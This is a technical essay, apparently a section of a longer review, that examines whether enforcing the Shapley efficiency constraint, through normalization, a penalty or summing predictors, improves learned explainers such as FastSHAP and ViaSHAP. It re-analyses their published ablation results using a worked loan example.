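Jethani and colleagues used neither normalization nor a penalty for their image explainers, and the explainers still scored well on the inclusion and exclusion tests. Normalizing the finished explainers' outputs could not have changed those scores, because the tests rank patches by signed attribution.

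### Penalizing the gap

Another option is to leave the outputs unconstrained and add γg² to the training loss, where γ is a positive weight that the designer chooses. Jethani and colleagues call this efficiency regularization. A larger γ penalizes the gap more heavily, but no finite γ forces it to zero.

One can calculate how much of the gap survives in the loan example if training is perfect. The penalty treats all features alike, so it raises each attribution of the unconstrained fit by the same amount t. This adds 2.5t² to the average Shapley loss and leaves a gap of 0.18 − 3t. Minimizing 2.5t² + γ(0.18 − 3t)² gives

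remaining gap = 0.18 / (1 + 3.6γ).

| γ | Sum of attributions | Remaining gap | Curvature ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.420 | 0.180 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.468 | 0.132 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.561 | 0.039 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.595 | 0.005 | 92.5 |
| 100 | 0.5995 | 0.0005 | 902.5 |

At its optimum, the penalty amounts to partial normalization. With γ = 0.1, the value Jethani and colleagues tested, it would close only about a quarter of the gap here. The penalty is also equivalent to giving the full set a finite weight in the regression.

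A regression solver can handle quite large weights, but gradient training struggles more with them. The last column of the table shows how sharply the loss curves when the attributions rise or fall together, compared with when they move apart. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the most sharply curved direction, or it overshoots and the loss grows. At γ = 100, such steps are hundreds of times too small for learning the differences between features, which an explanation is mostly meant to show. Jethani and colleagues warn that a very large γ makes gradient-based training ineffective.

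Their full training algorithm lets a designer combine the penalty with normalization. It computes the penalty from the raw outputs, since the gap is always zero after normalization. But there is little reason to train the network to produce the right sum if normalization will correct it anyway, and they set the penalty weight γ to zero for their tabular explainers.

### Giving some features more of the gap

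An equal split makes sense when nothing is known about which attributions are wrong. But sampling estimators compute each attribution as an average of many sampled contributions, and the spread of those contributions indicates how reliable the average is.

Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, use this to correct their estimates. Their method explains a classifier's probabilities for all classes together, so each attribution is a vector rather than a single number, but the correction works in the same way. They considered equal shares and rejected them, because they wanted the attributions with the highest variance to move the most. The share of the gap that feature i receives is

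wᵢ = uᵢ / (1 + u₁ + … + uₙ), with uᵢ = (variance of feature i) / (ε × largest variance),

where ε is one millionth. The shares are thus proportional to the variances. They sum to very slightly less than one, which leaves at most about a millionth of the gap. Noé and colleagues adapted the scheme from the sampling estimator in the SHAP software library.

In the loan example, work history adds 0.1 in half of the orders of arrival and 0.4 in the other half. Debts add 0.5 or 0.2 equally often, so their variance is the same. The postcode always adds zero and has no variance. If a sampling estimator had produced the estimates 0.20, 0.30 and 0.00, this method would split the gap of 0.1 equally between work history and debts, giving the exact values of 0.25 and 0.35.

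Another approach is to multiply all the attributions by the same number, here 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Zhang and colleagues trace this approach to a 1979 paper by Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley.

| Correction | Work history | Debts | Postcode | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.0050 |
| Equal shares | 0.233 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.0017 |
| Rescaling | 0.240 | 0.360 | 0.000 | 0.0002 |
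| Shares by variance | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0 |

Splitting the gap equally does worst of the three corrections in this example, but it is the only one that can never increase the total squared error. Rescaling is unreliable when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel, because the factor can then become very large or negative. Weighting by variance can increase the error when a high-variance estimate happens to be accurate. If the estimates were 0.25, 0.30 and 0, and work history had by far the highest sampled variance, nearly all of the gap would go to work history and the squared error would rise from 0.0025 to about 0.005.

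Weighting by variance is also hard to apply to a learned explainer. A trained network outputs one number per feature, not a sample of contributions from which to compute a variance, so the designer would need another way to estimate each output's reliability.

Stiller and colleagues also divide the gap unequally, but they do so because their features are regions of space that can differ in size. Their explainer outputs a continuous map of attributions. Each region receives a share of the gap in proportion to its area, so the correction adds the same amount at every point on the map. On a grid of equal cells, this is the same as an equal split.

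### What the correction costs

Every version of the correction needs v(N) and v(∅). Stiller and colleagues count one pass through the explainer and two through the explained model for each explanation. The baseline prediction, v(∅), is often the same for every input, so one can compute it once and store it. That leaves one evaluation of the explained model per input, which is usually the prediction the user wanted explained. If the value function uses a surrogate, this evaluation is an extra pass through the surrogate. During training, v(N) adds one evaluation to the 32 to 64 that Jethani and colleagues already use for each input's subsets.

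This takes little computation compared with the alternatives. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to match the accuracy of Jethani and colleagues' explainer. Training the explainer takes more computation. Stiller and colleagues calculate that their explainer saves computation overall only after roughly 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the problem and the method it replaces.

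A penalty avoids the extra evaluation at inference, but the attributions then sum only approximately to the prediction. Alkhatib and colleagues use a network whose prediction is the sum of its own attributions, so the sum is exact without the extra evaluation.

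## Does enforcing the sum bring learned attributions closer to the exact Shapley values?

Correcting an explainer's outputs so that they have the right sum never increases its total squared error, because the correction is a projection. But this doesn't establish whether the improvement is large enough to matter, or whether normalizing during training produces a better explainer than correcting the outputs of an unconstrained one. Jethani and colleagues compared these options in 2021, when they introduced FastSHAP, and normalizing during training gave by far the lowest error. Three later explainers use some form of normalization, but the papers that introduce them don't test whether it helps.

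### The FastSHAP ablation

Jethani and colleagues ran an ablation, comparing six variants of their explainers to measure what normalization and an efficiency penalty each contribute. They normalized during both training and inference, only at inference, or not at all, and tried each option with and without the penalty, which had weight γ = 0.1.

They tested all six on two tabular datasets. The Census data has 12 features, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The Bankruptcy data has 96 features, and the model predicts whether a company fails. Both models are ensembles of gradient-boosted trees, with a neural surrogate to handle masked inputs. The explainers are small networks with two or three layers of 128 units.

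The table gives each variant's average distance from the converged KernelSHAP values. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the total squared error, and the ℓ1 distance is the total absolute error.

| Normalization | Penalty | Census ℓ2 | Census ℓ1 | Bankruptcy ℓ2 | Bankruptcy ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.0501 | 0.1933 | 0.0408 | 0.3474 |
| None | Yes | 0.0513 | 0.1926 | 0.0474 | 0.4490 |
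| Inference only | No | 0.0406 | 0.1512 | 0.0407 | 0.3450 |
| Inference only | Yes | 0.0452 | 0.1671 | 0.0473 | 0.4471 |
| Training and inference | No | 0.0229 | 0.0863 | 0.0295 | 0.2436 |
| Training and inference | Yes | 0.0261 | 0.0971 | 0.0320 | 0.2740 |

Normalizing during training cut the ℓ2 distance to the exact Shapley values by 54% on Census and 28% on Bankruptcy, compared with no normalization. A sampling estimator's error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so it would need nearly five times as many samples to improve this much on Census and nearly twice as many on Bankruptcy. Correcting the sum only at inference reduced the distance by 19% on Census and by almost nothing on Bankruptcy.

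The penalty made the attributions worse in eleven of twelve comparisons. The exception was the ℓ1 distance on Census without normalization, which fell from 0.1933 to 0.1926. The largest increase was about 30%, in the ℓ1 distance on Bankruptcy. Jethani and colleagues tried only one penalty weight, and a smaller one might do less harm.

This evidence is thin. It covers only two datasets, and without error bars we can't tell how much the numbers would change if the explainers were retrained from a different random seed. The advantage of normalizing during training is probably real, because it is large and appears on both datasets, with and without the penalty. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, such as the 8% increase in ℓ2 distance on Bankruptcy when the penalty was added to training-time normalization.

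### Where the improvement comes from

The Bankruptcy figures for no normalization and inference-only normalization are nearly identical, so the two rows probably come from the same trained network, without and with the final correction. If so, the projection proof already implies that the correction could not have increased the ℓ2 distance, and only the size of the drop is informative.

That size gives a rough estimate of the efficiency gap g. Normalization reduces the total squared error by g²/n, where n is the number of features, so if every prediction had the average error, the gap would be about 0.10 in predicted probability on Census and 0.03 on Bankruptcy. Spreading a gap of 0.03 across Bankruptcy's 96 features means the final correction changes each attribution by only about 0.0003.

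The gap was probably small there because the Shapley loss already penalizes errors in the sum heavily when there are many features. It penalizes an error in the overall level of the attributions about 25 times as much as an error in the differences between them for 12 features, and about 400 times as much for 96.

After normalization, any remaining error comes from how the explainer divides the total among the features. On Census, this error was 0.0406 when Jethani and colleagues normalized only at inference and 0.0229 when they also normalized during training. Both explainers produce exactly the right sum, so the one normalized during training must have learned to divide it better. The better division accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement on Census and nearly all of it on Bankruptcy.

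Perfect training would remove this difference, and Jethani and colleagues don't explain why it appears in practice. A likely reason is that an unconstrained explainer has to learn both to reproduce the model's predictions and to divide them among the features, while an explainer normalized during training only has to learn the division. This explanation is an inference.

The loan example shows how an error in the total can lead to errors in the differences between attributions. Suppose the explainer outputs 0.30 for work history, 0.40 for debts and 0.05 for the postcode. Each number is 0.05 too high, but the differences between them are right. Training then draws the subset containing work history and debts, for which the model's output is 0.6. Without normalization, their attributions sum to 0.70, so the update lowers both but not the postcode's, which makes their differences from the postcode's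 attribution wrong. With normalization, the loss uses the corrected values 0.25, 0.35 and 0. The first two sum to 0.6, so the update changes nothing.

These disturbances cancel out over many subsets, but they make each training step noisier. Across all six subsets in the example, the squared errors total about 0.22 without normalization and 0.09 with it.

The variant that combines the penalty with training-time normalization gives this explanation some support. Normalization already makes the final sum exact, so the penalty only makes the network learn the total as well. With the penalty added, the ℓ2 distance rose from 0.0229 to 0.0261 on Census and from 0.0295 to 0.0320 on Bankruptcy, about a fifth of the way to the error of inference-only normalization. An increase of this size is plausible because a penalty with γ = 0.1 puts roughly a quarter as much pressure on the sum as the unconstrained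 Shapley loss does by itself.

The penalty also seems to have made the sum more accurate but its division among features less accurate. Without normalization, the penalty reduced the estimated gap on Census from about 0.10 to about 0.08, but the error in the division rose from 0.0406 to 0.0452. Overall, the explainer was slightly further from the exact Shapley values.

Normalizing during training improved the division by 28% on Bankruptcy and 44% on Census, even though the pressure on the sum is much stronger on Bankruptcy. This suggests that the pressure isn't the whole explanation. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, and a small network may struggle to divide a prediction among Bankruptcy's 96 features.

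### Image explainers without the constraint

For images, Jethani and colleagues used neither normalization nor a penalty, and reported that the explainer still produced high-quality explanations, based on inclusion and exclusion tests. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.42 on exclusion, where lower is better, and 0.78 on inclusion, where higher is better. On Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes, it scored 0.51 on exclusion and 0.79 on inclusion.

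Both exclusion scores were the best of the eight methods tested, but on Imagenette the lead over GradCAM, a gradient-based method, was 0.01, which is within the margin of error. The inclusion scores were good but not the best.

So an explainer can do well on these tests without the constraint. Whether it would have done better with the constraint is unknown, because Jethani and colleagues didn't train a normalized explainer on the same images. The nearest comparison in their results is with KernelSHAP run on the same surrogate, which satisfies the efficiency axiom exactly:

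| Method | Sum enforced | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned explainer | No | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP on the surrogate | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

KernelSHAP did worse on exclusion and better on inclusion, but the constraint is not the only difference between it and the explainer. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with the SHAP library's default settings and described its explanations as noisy. Covert and colleagues later found that it needs more than 100,000 model evaluations to converge for a vision transformer with 196 patches.

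Normalizing during training could have changed the explainer's scores, whereas correcting its outputs after training would not have. Normalizing during training also helped most on the tabular data, so it is the option most worth testing on images.

### What later explainers do

Covert and colleagues returned to the constraint in 2022, in work on images. Their explainer, ViT Shapley, is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They liken the normalization they apply during training to softmax, the standard final layer that makes a classifier's probabilities sum to one. Their error bound gave them a theoretical reason to include the normalization.

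Covert and colleagues estimate that ViT Shapley is as accurate as KernelSHAP run with roughly 120,000 model evaluations. ViT Shapley also had the best insertion and deletion scores on both Imagenette and a set of bone and joint X-rays. These metrics work like inclusion and exclusion but measure the predicted probability of a class.

These results don't show how much normalization contributed. The paper's ablation compares six designs, which differ in whether the network starts from a trained model, how much of it is then retrained and what its final layers look like. Their test losses range from 4.318 to 4.351, but the ablation doesn't test the effect of leaving out normalization. Comparing ViT Shapley with the unconstrained image explainer from 2021 wouldn't help either, because the two explain different classifiers and their tests measure different quantities.

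Beechey and Şimşek normalized attributions only at inference in their 2025 reinforcement-learning explainer, an approach that did worse in the FastSHAP ablation. They describe FastSHAP as doing the same, but Jethani and colleagues normalized their tabular explainers during training.

Beechey and Şimşek could have tested the choice again in reinforcement learning. Their smallest version of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, has only eight features and 53 states, so they could compute exact Shapley values. They trained each explainer 20 times, and its mean squared error fell below 0.01. But they don't report the error before the correction, or any results for an explainer normalized during training.

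Approximating the value function is another source of error. Explainers trained on a learned approximation settled at a higher error than those trained on the exact function. Normalization can't remove most of this error, because a wrong value for a partly masked input changes how the explainer divides the total among the features, and normalization doesn't change that division.

Stiller and colleagues' 2026 training algorithm makes normalization optional, but they left it on for the results they report. Their ablations vary other choices, such as the baseline input and the training resolutions.

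Their results show that attributions can have exactly the right sum and still be inaccurate. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, they compared the explainer's attributions with reference attributions from a sampling estimator that used 300,000 model evaluations. The typical error was 10% of the size of the reference attributions when the input was divided into 64 regions, and 48% with 1,024 regions. The constraint fixes only the total, so with 1,024 regions the network still has to learn 1,023 independent numbers.

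### Testing normalization without exact Shapley values

Exact Shapley values are expensive, which may be one reason why later papers didn't repeat the ablation. But comparing training-time with inference-only normalization doesn't require them. When attributions have the right sum, the algebra behind the error bound of Covert and colleagues gives an exact relationship:

average squared distance to the exact Shapley values = 2H × (L − L\*),

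where L and L\* are again the Shapley losses of the explainer and of the exact values, and H is the same sum as in the bound.

In the loan example, an equal split of 0.2 per feature has the right sum. Its average loss over the six subsets is 0.0367, compared with 0.0150 for the Shapley values. Multiplying the difference of 0.0217 by 2H, which is 3 for three features, gives 0.065. This equals the total squared distance between the equal split and the Shapley values of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.

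The unknown L\* is the same for any two explainers of the same model and value function, so it cancels when their losses are subtracted. A designer could therefore train one explainer with normalization and one without, correct the outputs of both, and measure their Shapley losses on new inputs. The explainer with the lower loss is closer to the exact Shapley values on average. Covert and colleagues already use this loss to choose between network designs, so testing normalization would take one more training run.

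A fair comparison requires correcting both explainers first, because the raw loss favours an explainer that ignores the sum. The faithfulness score that Stiller and colleagues report has the same problem, because it is the Shapley loss on a different scale. It measures how much of the variation in the model's masked outputs the attributions account for, with a maximum of 1. In the loan example, the unconstrained fit scores 0.84 and the exact Shapley values score only 0.59.

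The final correction doesn't change some other common scores. One is the correlation between estimated and reference attributions, which Stiller and colleagues also report. Adding the same amount to every attribution leaves it unchanged. Another is sensitivity-n, which Covert and colleagues use. It takes random subsets of features of a fixed size and correlates the sum of each subset's attributions with the drop in the model's output when those features are removed. An equal correction adds the same amount to every sum, so the correlation stays the same.

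Covert and colleagues also calculate this correlation across subsets of all sizes, and the correction can change that result. But dividing every attribution by ten would still give the same score.

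## Does enforcing the sum change how well a model predicts?

Enforcing the sum can change predictions only in a summing predictor, a model whose prediction is the sum of the attributions it outputs. In principle, it does not reduce such a model's accuracy. In the main experiment on the question, Alkhatib and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy, but they probably tested a narrower condition than the sum itself.

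### A sum can represent any predictor

Any function f that gives a prediction for an input x with n features can be written as a sum of attributions by setting each one to φᵢ(x) = f(x)/n. These attributions are useless as an explanation because every feature gets the same credit, but the predictions are unchanged. Requiring a model to predict by summing attributions therefore doesn't rule out any predictor.

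This works because each attribution may depend on all the features, whereas each term in a generalized additive model (GAM) depends on only one. Suppose a lender scores applicants 0 if they have neither a short work history nor debts, 0.1 if they have only the short history, 0.2 if they have only the debts, and 0.6 if they have both. A GAM that gets the first three scores right must give 0.3 to the applicant with both. A summing predictor can get all four right, because it can attribute 0.1 to work history and 0.2 to debts when each occurs alone, but 0.25 and 0.35 when they occur together. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) trains GAMs that output their own Shapley values in one pass, and proves that such models have limited representation power. Those limits don't apply to summing predictors in general.

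Requiring the attributions to be exact Shapley values adds only one restriction, that the baseline prediction v(∅) be zero. If a function meets this restriction, its Shapley values sum to its full prediction, so a network that outputs those values makes the same predictions as the original function.

Even requiring the baseline prediction to be zero can't lower the best AUC a model could reach on a yes-or-no label. Subtracting the baseline from every score meets the requirement without changing the ranking of the cases, and AUC depends only on that ranking.

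Predicting with the sum of the attributions usually doesn't reduce what a network of limited size can compute. If the last layer is linear, each attribution is a weighted sum of the same hidden values. Adding these weighted sums gives another weighted sum of those values, so the network can compute the same functions as one with a single output and the same hidden layers.

Enforcing the sum can still change training. Plain gradient descent on the prediction error gives all n sets of output weights the same update, so their sum moves n times as far as a single set would. This raises the effective learning rate in the last layer, which may help or hurt.

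### How ViaSHAP learns to predict and explain at once

ViaSHAP, a predictor by Alkhatib and colleagues, outputs an attribution for every feature for each class and adds these up to get the class's score. A link function, such as the sigmoid, can then turn the scores into probabilities.

Their main version is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), in which each connection carries a learned one-variable function instead of a single weight. It has three hidden layers, of 64, 128 and 64 units. The loss has two parts: the prediction loss, which compares the prediction with the true label, and β times the Shapley loss. A training step goes as follows:

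1. Run the network on the full input, sum its attributions to get the prediction, and compute the prediction loss.
2. Draw a subset S of the features, with probability proportional to its Shapley kernel weight.
3. Replace the features outside S with their average values, run the same network again, and sum its outputs to get v(S).
4. Run it on an input where every feature has its average value, and sum the outputs to get v(∅).
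5. Compute the Shapley loss, [ v(S) − v(∅) − (sum of the attributions from step 1 over the features in S) ]².
6. Add β times this to the prediction loss and adjust the network's parameters.

The default is β = 10, with 32 subsets for each input.

Suppose the network outputs 0.22, 0.33 and 0.05 for the loan applicant, which gives a score of 0.60. Step 2 draws work history and debts. With the postcode masked, the outputs sum to 0.58, and with everything masked they sum to 0.02. The attributions for work history and debts should therefore sum to 0.58 − 0.02 = 0.56. They sum to 0.22 + 0.33 = 0.55, so the squared error is 0.0001.

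ViaSHAP uses one network to produce both its attributions and its predictions, so each training update changes both. It can therefore lower its Shapley loss either by improving its attributions or by changing its predictions so that attributions fit them more easily. A learned explainer such as FastSHAP can lower the loss only by improving its attributions, because the model it explains is fixed.

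If the Shapley loss were zero for every input and subset, ViaSHAP would be a generalized additive model (GAM). For a subset containing only feature i, zero loss requires φᵢ(x) = v({i}) − v(∅). The right side depends only on feature i, so the prediction would be a sum of one-feature terms. The sum constraint allows a model to use interactions between features, but the Shapley loss discourages them.

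This also limits Alkhatib and colleagues' proof for their method. They argue that a network that minimizes the Shapley loss outputs exact Shapley values, but they assume that the minimum is zero, which is possible only for a GAM. A weaker result holds for other models. Among networks that compute the same predictions and have a baseline prediction of zero, the one with the lowest Shapley loss outputs the exact values because it solves the constrained regression.

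The KAN version had the best average AUC rank of seven models on 25 tabular datasets, although its lead over two standard methods, XGBoost and random forests, wasn't statistically significant. A model whose attributions must sum to its prediction can therefore predict well, but finding out whether the constraint reduces accuracy requires comparing models with and without it.

### What the constraint adds to a model that already sums

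For an ordinary explainer, the efficiency gap is v(N) − v(∅) minus the sum of the attributions. In ViaSHAP that sum is v(N), so the two cancel:

efficiency gap = v(N) − v(∅) − v(N) = −v(∅).

When features are masked by their averages, the baseline prediction v(∅) is the same for every input, so the efficiency axiom requires only that this prediction be zero for each class.

When the baseline v(∅) is nonzero, the attributions sum to v(N) instead of v(N) − v(∅). The differences between them still come from the masked outputs, as in the regression, so if training is otherwise perfect, each attribution is too high by v(∅)/n.

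Suppose every score in the loan example rises by 0.06, so that the baseline is 0.06 and the applicant's score is 0.66. The exact Shapley values are still 0.25, 0.35 and 0, but a summing predictor would output 0.27, 0.37 and 0.02. Alkhatib and colleagues use three measures of similarity to the exact values, and this error hardly affects them:

- Cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two sets of attributions but ignores their overall scale, would be 0.999.
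- Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the features, would be a perfect 1.
- R², which also penalizes errors in scale and level and equals 1 for a perfect match, would be 0.98.

The Shapley loss already constrains the baseline. Masking a fully masked input changes nothing, so v(S) equals v(∅) and the loss is the squared sum of the attributions in S. This loss is zero for every subset only if all the attributions are zero, which makes v(∅) zero too. Alkhatib and colleagues use this to derive a bound on the baseline that shrinks to zero as the Shapley loss does.

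But the loss doesn't reach zero when features interact, and a different baseline can then give a lower loss. In the original loan example, with the baseline at zero, the exact Shapley values leave a total squared error of 0.090. Lowering only the baseline to −0.1, with the attributions and other outputs unchanged, reduces the error to 0.030. For other applicants, a higher baseline may reduce the error instead, so the net effect is hard to predict. An explicit constraint could make some difference, though probably a small one.

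### The efficiency ablation

Alkhatib and colleagues trained the KAN version with and without the efficiency constraint on the same 25 datasets, which have between 5 and 220 features. Eighteen of the datasets have a yes-or-no label. They used no link function, so each prediction was the sum of the attributions. For the exact Shapley values, they ran the unbiased version of KernelSHAP until it converged.

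They found no significant difference in AUC or in any of the three similarity measures. Counting the datasets on which each model scored higher, from the printed averages, gives a similar picture:

| Measure | Higher with the constraint | Higher without it | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Cosine similarity | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 11 | 13 | 1 |
| R² | 9 | 13 | 3 |

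The constrained model's AUC was 0.001 higher on average, and the two models were within 0.003 of each other on 19 of the 25 datasets. The constrained model's largest advantage was on Satellite, where AUC was 0.944 with the constraint and 0.926 without it. Its largest disadvantage was on PC2, a dataset for predicting software defects, where AUC was 0.659 with the constraint and 0.670 without it.

The PC2 gap is well within the variation across training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.05. The Satellite gap is about 3.5 times its standard error, assuming five runs of each model. That would be fairly strong evidence if Satellite were the only dataset tested, but with 25 datasets, at least one gap this large relative to its standard error would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

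The similarity results vary more. With the constraint, R² rose from 0.851 to 0.901 on JM1, another software dataset, and fell from 0.967 to 0.929 on Pollen. The biggest change was on Fars, which has eight classes, where R² fell from 0.994 to 0.895.

The Fars result is probably a mistake. The constrained model's cosine similarity and rank correlation for Fars are identical to those for Heloc, a different dataset, down to the standard deviations, and so is the average R². Elsewhere in the paper, Alkhatib and colleagues compare ViaSHAP without a link function to FastSHAP and report an R² of 0.994 for ViaSHAP on Fars. If that figure is right, the constraint made no difference on Fars.

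The same comparison shows that the other R² values are uncertain too. On Satellite, ViaSHAP's R² is 0.873 in that comparison, but the constrained model's is 0.814 in the ablation, even though the cosine similarity and rank correlation are the same in both. The 0.059 difference is larger than any effect of the constraint on R² except the doubtful one on Fars.

### What did the unconstrained model leave out?

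The paper doesn't explain how the unconstrained model was made. The training algorithm has no separate step or penalty that enforces the sum and could be switched off. The constrained model's AUCs match those the paper gives elsewhere for the default ViaSHAP without a link function, so the constrained model seems to be the default and the unconstrained model seems to be a version with something removed.

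Both models probably predict by summing their attributions, since Alkhatib and colleagues define ViaSHAP that way. If so, the ablation tested only whether the baseline prediction should be zero. It would have tested the effect of summing if the unconstrained model had a separate output for its predictions, but the paper doesn't describe such a model.

The paper also doesn't report either model's baseline prediction. If the Shapley loss had already brought the unconstrained model's baseline close to zero, the two models would have been nearly the same, and a null result would be unsurprising. Running each trained network once on a fully masked input would check this.

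### Letting the baseline vary

Alkhatib and colleagues also trained a second version of ViaSHAP, whose prediction is the sum of the attributions plus a learned constant δ, called a bias term. With this term, the model no longer has to predict zero for the average input. That requirement can be unreasonable, for example when the average input looks much more like one class than another, or when the task is to predict a quantity such as a price.

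The bias δ appears in both v(S) and v(∅), so it cancels out of the Shapley loss, and only the prediction loss determines its value. The attributions now sum to the prediction minus δ. If they sum to zero on the fully masked input, the baseline prediction is δ, and the attributions satisfy the efficiency axiom without requiring the baseline to be zero.

Here too, neither AUC nor similarity to the exact Shapley values differed significantly. AUC was higher with the bias on 13 datasets, lower on 7 and tied on 5. The average difference was again about 0.001, this time in favor of the more flexible model.

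However, on a dataset about choosing methods for automated theorem proving, the bias lowered AUC from 0.810 to 0.761. This drop is much larger than the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.003). The attributions moved closer to the exact Shapley values, with R² rising from 0.429 to 0.612. This is one reason to measure prediction accuracy and attribution accuracy separately.

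The default model is the baseline in both experiments, so their results can be compared. The table gives the average AUCs and standard deviations for the datasets with the largest differences.

| Dataset | Unconstrained | Default | With a bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.926 ± 0.006 | 0.944 ± 0.010 | 0.964 ± 0.022 |
| PC2 | 0.670 ± 0.046 | 0.659 ± 0.060 | 0.689 ± 0.031 |
| MC1 | 0.942 ± 0.011 | 0.952 ± 0.011 | 0.942 ± 0.013 |
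| JM1 | 0.691 ± 0.026 | 0.686 ± 0.025 | 0.703 ± 0.025 |
| Theorem proving | 0.809 ± 0.007 | 0.810 ± 0.006 | 0.761 ± 0.003 |

On Satellite, freeing the baseline with a bias term raised AUC by another 0.020, which suggests that a zero baseline was not what helped. On the theorem-proving dataset, removing the constraint had almost no effect but adding a bias lowered AUC by 0.049, so the drop probably came from something about training with the bias rather than from the nonzero baseline it allows. Neither dataset gives much evidence that the constraint itself matters.

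The two experiments also aren't independent, because they share the default model. If that model happened to train unusually well or badly on some dataset, both comparisons would be off by the same amount.

### How much the null result tells us

When a test finds no significant difference between two models, chance could plausibly have produced differences as large as those observed. One model may still be better, because a test with few datasets or very noisy training could easily miss a real effect.

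Alkhatib and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which leaves out ties, ranks the remaining datasets by the size of the difference between the two models, and adds up the ranks of the datasets each model wins. For the AUCs printed in the efficiency ablation, the totals are 110 for the constrained model and 61 for the unconstrained one. If the constraint had no effect, totals at least this unequal would occur about 30% of the time.

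Because the test uses ranks, it can hide a large effect on one dataset. In the bias experiment, theorem proving has the largest difference and so gets the highest rank, but it would get the same rank if AUC had fallen by 0.3 instead of 0.049. The test measures whether one model tends to do better across datasets, not whether the choice of model ever matters.

In the efficiency ablation, the 95% confidence interval for the constraint's effect on average AUC is about −0.001 to +0.003, treating the 25 datasets as a random sample of similar problems. Someone who regards a change of 0.005 as negligible can therefore conclude that the average effect is negligible, which the significance test alone wouldn't justify. Effects on particular datasets could still be larger, and the interval applies only to whatever the unconstrained model left out.

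Without Fars, the average difference in R² is −0.001, with an interval that is also fairly narrow, from about −0.011 to +0.009. This helps explain how the result fits with the earlier findings on FastSHAP.

### Why FastSHAP gained from the constraint

Jethani and colleagues found that normalizing during training cut FastSHAP's distance to the exact Shapley values by 28% on one dataset and 54% on another. ViaSHAP's ablation showed no such improvement. Both results can be right because the constraint plays a different role in each method.

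Without normalization, a FastSHAP explainer has to use masked inputs to infer the total that its attributions for each input should sum to. Normalization supplies that total. In ViaSHAP, v(N) is the sum of the network's own attributions, and if both models in the ablation predict by summing, this holds with or without the constraint. The constraint can then correct only v(∅), a single number for each class.

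Put another way, FastSHAP's ablation removed the connection between the attributions and the full prediction, and ViaSHAP's ablation probably left that connection in place.

Too little data is a less likely explanation for the disagreement. Without the constraint, ViaSHAP's average R² was about 0.87, again leaving out Fars. Cutting the distance to the exact values by 28% would cut the squared error by about half and raise the average R² by about 0.06, which the interval above excludes.

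Alkhatib and colleagues also trained FastSHAP explainers on finished ViaSHAP models and compared the two sets of attributions. By cosine similarity, ViaSHAP's own attributions were closer to the exact values on 18 datasets, FastSHAP's were closer on 4, and the two tied on 3. ViaSHAP could adjust its predictions to suit its attributions during training, while FastSHAP had to explain a fixed model, so it would be wrong to credit the difference to the sum constraint.

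The ViaSHAP experiments leave open what would happen to predictive accuracy if the model stopped summing altogether.

### Comparing summing and non-summing networks

Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, come closer to testing the sum itself. A tabular foundation model trains once on a huge number of synthetic datasets. It then takes the labeled rows of a new dataset as part of its input and predicts the unlabeled rows without further training. Their model, ShapPFN, uses the main layers of nanoTabPFN, a small existing model. NanoTabPFN computes its prediction from the internal representation of the missing label, whereas ShapPFN outputs a contribution for each feature and adds these to a base term computed from the labeled rows.

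Sena and Azevedo trained three models on the same kind of synthetic data and tested them on 45 real datasets:

| Model | Predicts by summing | Shapley loss | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoTabPFN | No | No | 0.848 |
| ShapPFN, architecture only | Yes | No | 0.837 |
| ShapPFN, full method | Yes | Yes | 0.848 |

The first two rows isolate the change of architecture, which Sena and Azevedo say slightly reduces performance. The summing model did worse on 32 datasets, better on 12 and the same on one. If neither model were better, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.004.

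But the 45 results come from the same trained networks, so they aren't independent evidence about the architecture. One unlucky training run could lower the scores on many datasets at once, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. The drop also varied across datasets. AUC fell by 0.085 on a dataset for detecting diseased trees and by 0.067 on one about DNA sequences, but it rose by 0.035 on a software-defect dataset.

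The comparison also changes more than whether the attributions must sum to the prediction. ShapPFN reads its output from the features' representations instead of the label's, so the argument that summing a linear layer leaves the set of possible functions unchanged doesn't apply to it. The synthetic training datasets had only two to five features, and a design that adds one term per feature may not adapt well to dozens of them. The results only weakly support this. AUC fell by an average of 0.013 on the 31 test datasets with more than 11 columns and by 0.009 on the 14 with fewer columns, where the tree-disease dataset caused most of the drop.

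Adding the Shapley loss without changing the architecture brought ShapPFN's average back to 0.848. A summing network of this design can therefore match nanoTabPFN on average, so the lower score without the loss must come from training rather than from a limit on what the network can represent.

Large image classifiers can also predict by summing attributions. *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization* (Fan, Yang and Ma, 2025) divides each image into 196 patches and adds up the patches' attributions to get a score for each class. Masking a patch also removes its attribution from the sum, so the baseline prediction, with every patch masked, is exactly zero. The efficiency axiom then holds by construction, whereas in ViaSHAP a fully masked input still produces n attributions that need not sum to zero.

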